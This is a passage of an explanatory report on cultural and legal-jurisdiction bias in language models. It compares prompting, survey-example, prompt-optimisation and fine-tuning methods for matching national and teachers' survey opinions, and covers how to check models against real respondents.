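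The mistake is therefore better described as a "failure to ask". Bias explains who it harms, because a default to US law misleads someone in Munich but is harmless to someone in Ohio.

A model should ask which country a person lives in before answering a question about a deadline that affects their income, even when one country is the most likely guess. Suppose 70 per cent of the people who ask about unemployment insurance in English live in the United States (an invented figure). Assuming US law would be the best single guess, but it would give the other 30 per cent the wrong law. Asking would add one message for everyone, which may not be worth it for a question about jaywalking.

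Chatbot apps may also be able to estimate a user's location, which these audits would have missed because they sent bare prompts to the models. Knowing the location would help in many cases, but someone on holiday in Spain may be asking about a flat in Leeds, so the answer should still specify which country's law it is based on.

Asking users where they live doesn't remove the bias that comes from a model knowing some places' law better than others'. The Sydney tenants in Curran and colleagues' test had, in effect, already said where they lived, and they still got worse answers than tenants in Los Angeles. If most errors come from assuming the wrong country's law, developers can prevent them by having the model ask, but if most come from missing knowledge, models need better sources for the places they know least about.

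### Lawyers and the public

Lawyers can tell a model which jurisdiction they are working in, so the greater danger for them is that it knows some countries' law better than others'. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), written for judges in England and Wales, warns that chatbots' view of the law is "often based heavily on US and historic law". Checking only that a cited law exists would have missed nearly all the errors in Curran and colleagues' study, which were wrong descriptions of real laws or references to the wrong part of them. Only 0.5 per cent of answers cited a law that didn't exist.

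Naming the country may not be enough either. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, give the example of someone who has lost a civil case in a US federal court and asks whether the deadline for an appeal is 30 days. It usually is, but it is 60 days if the other side is a federal agency. A model could cite the real 30-day rule, from the right country and the right court, and still be wrong. A lawyer would probably check for exceptions, but someone without a lawyer might give up after 30 days even if they still had time to appeal.

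Members of the public are also less likely to realise that they need to say which place they are asking about. The engineer may not know that unemployment insurance differs so much between countries, and an answer that names no country gives her no reason to suspect that it does. If models refused all legal questions, she would be protected from bad advice but would get no help from them. Taranukhin and Shwartz cite a finding that low-income Americans get no legal help, or not enough, for 92 per cent of their civil legal problems.

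They recommend that a model answer the part of a question it can support and request the details it needs for the rest. For example, it could explain how people usually claim unemployment benefit but leave out the deadline until the user names the country. Under their proposed scoring, a model that states an unsupported deadline as settled law would get no credit for how it handled the question, even if the rest of its answer was useful.

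Wang and Suresh also recommend that models ask which country applies, or at least state at the start which country an answer covers. They warn that frequent questions would be tiresome, especially for newcomers who don't know the official terms. The wording matters because most people can answer "Which country do you live and work in?" more easily than a request to specify the applicable jurisdiction. Neither study tested the remedy on users, so it is unclear how many would notice a label saying that an answer applies only to the United States.

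## What reduces the bias, and does it work for professional questions?

Asking users where they live can stop a model from applying the wrong country's law, but it doesn't help if the model misjudges what people in that country think. Researchers have tried to correct such misjudgments by naming the country in the prompt, by adding real survey answers or better instructions, and by training models further. These methods usually reduce the average error on questions about values, but they often make the answers worse for some countries. Only naming the country and further training seem to have been tried on a survey of a profession, and in both cases the survey was of teachers.

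### Naming the country

Country prompting takes almost no effort. In their 2024 audit, Tao and colleagues measured how far it moved the answers of five GPT models towards each country's position on the cultural map.

| Model | Average distance, no country named | Average distance, country named | Countries helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 73% |
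| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 78% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71% |

When the prompt named the country, GPT-4o's distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but its distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43, almost seven times its new distance from Jordan. Its distances from Luxembourg, Andorra and Switzerland also rose, from well under 1 to more than 2.

The same instruction can improve answers for one country and worsen them for another because it makes the model replace its default answers with whatever it associates with the country. The default for Jordan was so far off that even a rough approximation was an improvement. The default for Finland was already nearly right, so the largest possible gain was 0.20 and almost any large change would make the answers worse. Naming Finland in the prompt must have moved GPT-4o's answers by at least 2.23 units, the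 difference between the distances with and without the country named. The model may have exaggerated what sets Finns apart, but the distances alone can't show in which direction its answers moved.

A good default doesn't fully explain this, because Taiwan started at 2.40 and still worsened to 3.94. Users could name the country only where doing so helps, but they would need survey data to know where it does.

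Country prompting worked less well for teachers' views of AI, where it significantly increased the error as often as it reduced it. This may be because little of the models' training text was written by teachers.

### Adding survey answers to the prompt

A prompt can also include some of the answers that people in a country gave to a survey. In *Self-Alignment*, Choenni and Shutova (2025) used 237 questions that Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein had adapted from the World Values Survey. Each had two possible answers, such as that religion is important or unimportant. Before each question, Choenni and Shutova showed the model the five other questions with the most similar wording, along with the answer most people in the target country had given to each.

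On 117 of the questions, Meta's Llama 3 8B, answering in English, differed from the American majority at least one time in ten. The examples brought it closer to the majority on 73 per cent of these. Examples chosen at random helped less, so the content mattered. Cohere's Command R improved on 65 per cent of the questions where it had differed from the majority and stayed the same on 27 per cent.

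These figures exclude questions that a model already answered correctly every time, where the examples could only have lowered accuracy. Some of the gains may also be due to chance, because a question that the model got wrong once in ten tries would count as improved if the model got all ten right the next time.

*Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Leng and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on the same Llama model for 18 countries. The method did poorly on its own. Combined with country prompting, it raised the average alignment score from 66.2 to 67.3, where 100 would mean matching the majority answer to every question. That average includes both large gains and large losses.

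| Country | Country named | Country named, with survey examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bolivia | 60.4 | 68.8 |
| Thailand | 67.1 | 74.3 |
| India | 63.1 | 69.3 |
| China | 65.5 | 71.0 |
| Nigeria | 60.5 | 58.6 |
| Australia | 69.5 | 64.3 |
| United States | 70.3 | 65.0 |

As with country prompting, the biggest losses were in countries that the model had already represented fairly well.

Neither study included a professional question. The equivalent for teachers would be to show a model how French teachers responded to nine of the ten statements about AI and ask it to predict their response to the tenth. That might work well, but it requires already having most of the survey results.

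### Letting software write the prompt

Software can also search for a better instruction than a person would write. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* tests this on five open-weight models. A language model proposed instructions, and the software kept those that brought the target model's answers closest to real countries' positions on the cultural map. The researchers used 80 per cent of the countries for the search and the rest for testing, and repeated this five times so that every country was in a test group once.

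The table compares average distances with no country named, with the handwritten prompt "You are a citizen of X", and with the search method that did best overall.

| Model | No country | Handwritten | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.35 |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.09 | 2.01 | 1.50 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.36 |

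Prompt optimisation beat the handwritten prompt for four of the five models. The results also depended on which model proposed the instructions. When a very small model proposed them, only Llama 4 clearly benefited.

Each test used countries that were new to the software but the same ten survey questions. An instruction might have reduced the distances by changing how a model used the answer scales, for example by discouraging extreme answers, without making its answers more accurate for any country. The researchers did not test the method on a professional judgment, and they say it still needs testing on tasks such as summarising policy documents and sorting stakeholders' positions.

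### Fine-tuning on survey results

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so it needs access to the model's internal numbers as well as survey data. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, trained seven models to predict what share of a country's people chose each answer. The training data covered 150 World Values Survey questions in 46 countries. For each question, training reduced this quantity:

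loss = sum over all answers of human share × ln(human share / model share)

If people split evenly between two answers, the loss is 0.51 when the model predicts 90 and 10 per cent, but 0.02 when it predicts 60 and 40 per cent. Training therefore rewards a model for representing disagreement, not just the most popular answer.

The researchers also repeated the tests with the wrong country in the prompt to see how much of the improvement depended on naming the right one. The table shows results for a version of Llama 3 8B on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

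| Test | Untrained | Trained, wrong country named | Trained, right country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| New countries (African), training questions | 0.650 | 0.826 | 0.881 |
| New countries (African), new questions | 0.589 | 0.751 | 0.783 |
| Training countries, new questions | 0.585 | 0.756 | 0.777 |
| Average of all five tests | 0.613 | 0.786 | 0.823 |

On average, about four fifths of the improvement remained when the prompt named the wrong country. The model had mostly learned how survey answers are usually distributed, and only a little about how countries differ. On new questions, naming the right country added just 0.02 to 0.03. After training, all the models' predictions still varied less between countries than real answers do.

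Training a model on a few groups' answers can make it represent other groups less accurately. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) had models answer questions as members of 63 demographic groups from China, Slovakia and the United States, such as American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education. They then fine-tuned the Polish model Bielik on the five groups it represented worst, all American, using those groups' most common answers to 236 questions that were not about religion. They tested it on a question left out of the training, about how important God is in a person's life.

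Bielik's error fell by an average of 16.8 per cent for the five groups and by 10.4 per cent for Slovaks, who resemble Americans on this question, but it rose by 50.2 per cent for the much less religious Chinese groups. Bielik seems to have learned to give higher answers for everyone. The error for Chinese groups was low to begin with, and rose from about 0.17 to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the average error for all the American groups fell only from about 0.29 to 0.28, so the training did more harm than good overall.

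A small Qwen model did even worse. After it was trained on five Chinese groups, its error rose by 13.9 per cent for those groups and fell for Americans. Both results rest on a single test question about religion, which may be an unusually hard subject for this method.

### Training a model on its own answers

Xu and colleagues trained a model on what it already associated with each country, so they didn't need survey answers. Llama 3 8B wrote about 13,000 new questions based on 260 from the World Values Survey. It answered them first with no country named and then as a person from each of the 18 countries. The researchers kept only the roughly 62,000 answers that changed when the prompt named a country, and fine-tuned the model on them.

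The average alignment score rose from 66.2 to 67.3. Scores rose for 14 countries, with Kenya and Nigeria each gaining more than two points, and fell for China, Germany, Ethiopia and New Zealand. All 18 countries were part of the training, and the test used the survey questions on which the new ones were modeled, so the study can't show whether the gains would extend to other countries or subjects. The study also included no professional questions.

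### A test on teachers

In *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, Huang, Li and Shao (2026) come closest to testing fine-tuning on professional views. They used the 2018 round of TALIS, in which teachers answered 12 questions about how confident they felt in different classroom situations. They trained models on 12,000 teachers' answers to eight of the questions and tested them on teachers in other countries.

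The method uses two fine-tuned copies of a model. One copy learns what share of teachers choose each answer, and the other learns to fill in a whole questionnaire as a single teacher would. Software then selects among the completed questionnaires so that the overall shares match the first copy's predictions. For example, if 60 per cent of the questionnaires contain a yes to a question but the predicted share is 50 per cent, the software picks the ones with a yes less often. It never changes any answers, so each imaginary teacher's answers stay consistent with each other.

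When both the country and the question were new, the error of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B in predicting the shares fell from 0.078 to 0.018, where 0 is a perfect match, and its error on combinations of answers fell from 0.311 to 0.029. Training on one question at a time predicted the shares equally well but left an error of 0.159 on the combinations.

The study by Huang and colleagues is good evidence that fine-tuning can make a model better at representing teachers, but weaker evidence that it corrects cultural bias. They did not test a method with the wrong country named, so most of the gain could have come from learning how teachers answer in general, as in the study by Cao and colleagues. The new questions were also on the same subject as the training questions, and the teachers answered them years before ChatGPT existed.

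Repeating the experiment with the 2024 questions about AI would be a more direct test. Training on some countries' answers should at least stop models from overstating AI's benefits everywhere. To show that it had learned about individual countries, a model would also have to predict their answers more accurately than the international average does.

### More than a country's name

In the teacher audit, Tao and colleagues suggest that a country's name gives too little information about what shapes teachers' views, such as their experience, their schools' limits and national education policy. They propose adding details such as a school's technology and a teacher's knowledge of AI and approach to teaching.

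Such details could help because a model would no longer have to infer them. Finnish teachers are fairly sceptical of AI, but a model might predict enthusiasm because Finland has a reputation for advanced technology and good schools. If the prompt said that a teacher had no training in AI and had seen pupils hand in chatbot essays, the model could give a sensible answer even if its training data included nothing by Finnish teachers.

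But more detail doesn't always help. In Wang's study of the European Social Survey, adding education, income and employment to a country's name did not consistently improve the match. Those details may have had little to do with the questions, whereas training in AI is plainly relevant to a teacher's opinion of it. A model could also give such details too much weight.

Nobody appears to have tested richer prompts on teachers' views of AI. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026) reports a similar experiment with 114 invented workers in mining, manufacturing, transport and other industrial services. GPT-4.1-mini played each worker and answered a 24-item workplace questionnaire for a mixed, a supportive and a strained workplace. All 114 answered more favourably in the supportive workplace.

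The direction is plausible, but real workers are unlikely to react so uniformly. The experiment compared answers across prompts and models, but not with real workers' answers, so it can't show whether the shift was the right size. When GPT-4o-mini answered for the same workers, it chose the same answer as GPT-4.1-mini only 34.1 per cent of the time. Added context changes a model's answers, but there is little evidence that it makes them more accurate.

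TALIS could provide a proper test because it also covers teachers' training and use of AI. Researchers could give a model these details about real teachers and check whether it predicts the difference between trained and untrained teachers better than when it is given only their country.

### Correction or stereotype?

Steering can replace a model's default bias with a stereotype. Two of the methods above encourage this by treating a country or group as if everyone in it agreed. Choenni and Shutova scored a model by how often it gave the majority's answer, so if 55 per cent of people agree with a statement, a model that agrees every time gets a perfect score, even though the other 45 per cent don't. Czolgowski and Iyasele trained Bielik on each group's most common answer.

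Xu and colleagues run a similar risk. They assume that answers that change when the prompt names a country best represent that country, but stereotyped answers would change too. Training the model on the changed answers moved it closer to real survey answers in most of the countries, which suggests that the changes are partly accurate. Training on the answers that stayed the same made it less accurate for Asian and African countries.

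A stereotype can also be more accurate than a model's default answers. GPT-4o's portrait of Jordanians may have been crude, but it was much closer to their survey answers. That helps someone estimating average opinion in Jordan, but not a Jordanian who disagrees with the majority and wants advice about her own marriage. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* cites a finding by Zhou and colleagues that models less aligned with WEIRD populations were more likely to produce answers that conflict with human-rights principles.

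In professional use, steering makes sense when a model has to describe a profession's views, provided someone checks the result. It is much harder to justify when the model assesses a person, because telling it to mark like a Japanese teacher could simply add assumptions about Japanese teachers. A detailed marking scheme would be a better guide. None of these studies tested whether steering makes a model's marks or hiring decisions fairer. Corrections can also go too far, as An and colleagues found when newer models rating résumés favoured previously disadvantaged groups.

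One easy way to preserve disagreement is to ask the model what percentage of people would choose each answer. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite work by Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, who found that this method matched real opinion better than repeatedly asking for one person's answer.

### Checking a model against real people

Anyone who plans to rely on a model's account of a profession should first ask some of its members some of the same questions. The sample doesn't have to be large. In a random sample of 100 teachers, the share who agree with a statement will usually be within 10 percentage points of the figure for all teachers. Teachers in France and Viet Nam differ so widely on whether AI helps with lesson plans that even this rough estimate would show that a model is wrong if it gives the same answer for both countries. A sample of 100 teachers from three or four schools would be less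 reliable, because colleagues often share views.

Answers from groups that are more likely to be sampled need less weight. Tao and colleagues used the weights that TALIS supplies for this purpose. The researcher should also set some answers aside for testing the prompt, because a prompt tested on the same answers used to choose it will look better than it is.

The comparison should then cover three things:

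- **The wrong country.** If the model does almost as well when the prompt names a different country, it has learned little about the right one.
- **Separate groups.** Bielik's average change across the 58 groups outside its training was not statistically significant, although its answers got worse for 20 of the 23 Chinese groups. An average for all teachers could likewise hide large errors for those in rural schools.
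- **Ordinary sampling error.** Huang and colleagues repeatedly drew two random samples of real people from the European Social Survey and found an average difference of 0.007 between their answers. Their own method's error on new questions was 0.024, more than three times as large.

How much error is acceptable depends on the decision. Suppose a ministry will pay for AI training if most teachers want it. A 10-point error would not change the decision if the true share is 80 per cent, but could reverse it if the share is 55 per cent. Huang and colleagues say that simulated answers "must not replace human surveys in consequential decisions", even though their method did well with teachers.

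A check is valid only for the model version, prompt and subject it covered. This limits how much work a model can save, because people are most tempted to use one for questions nobody has asked real teachers, and its answers to those questions are the hardest to check.
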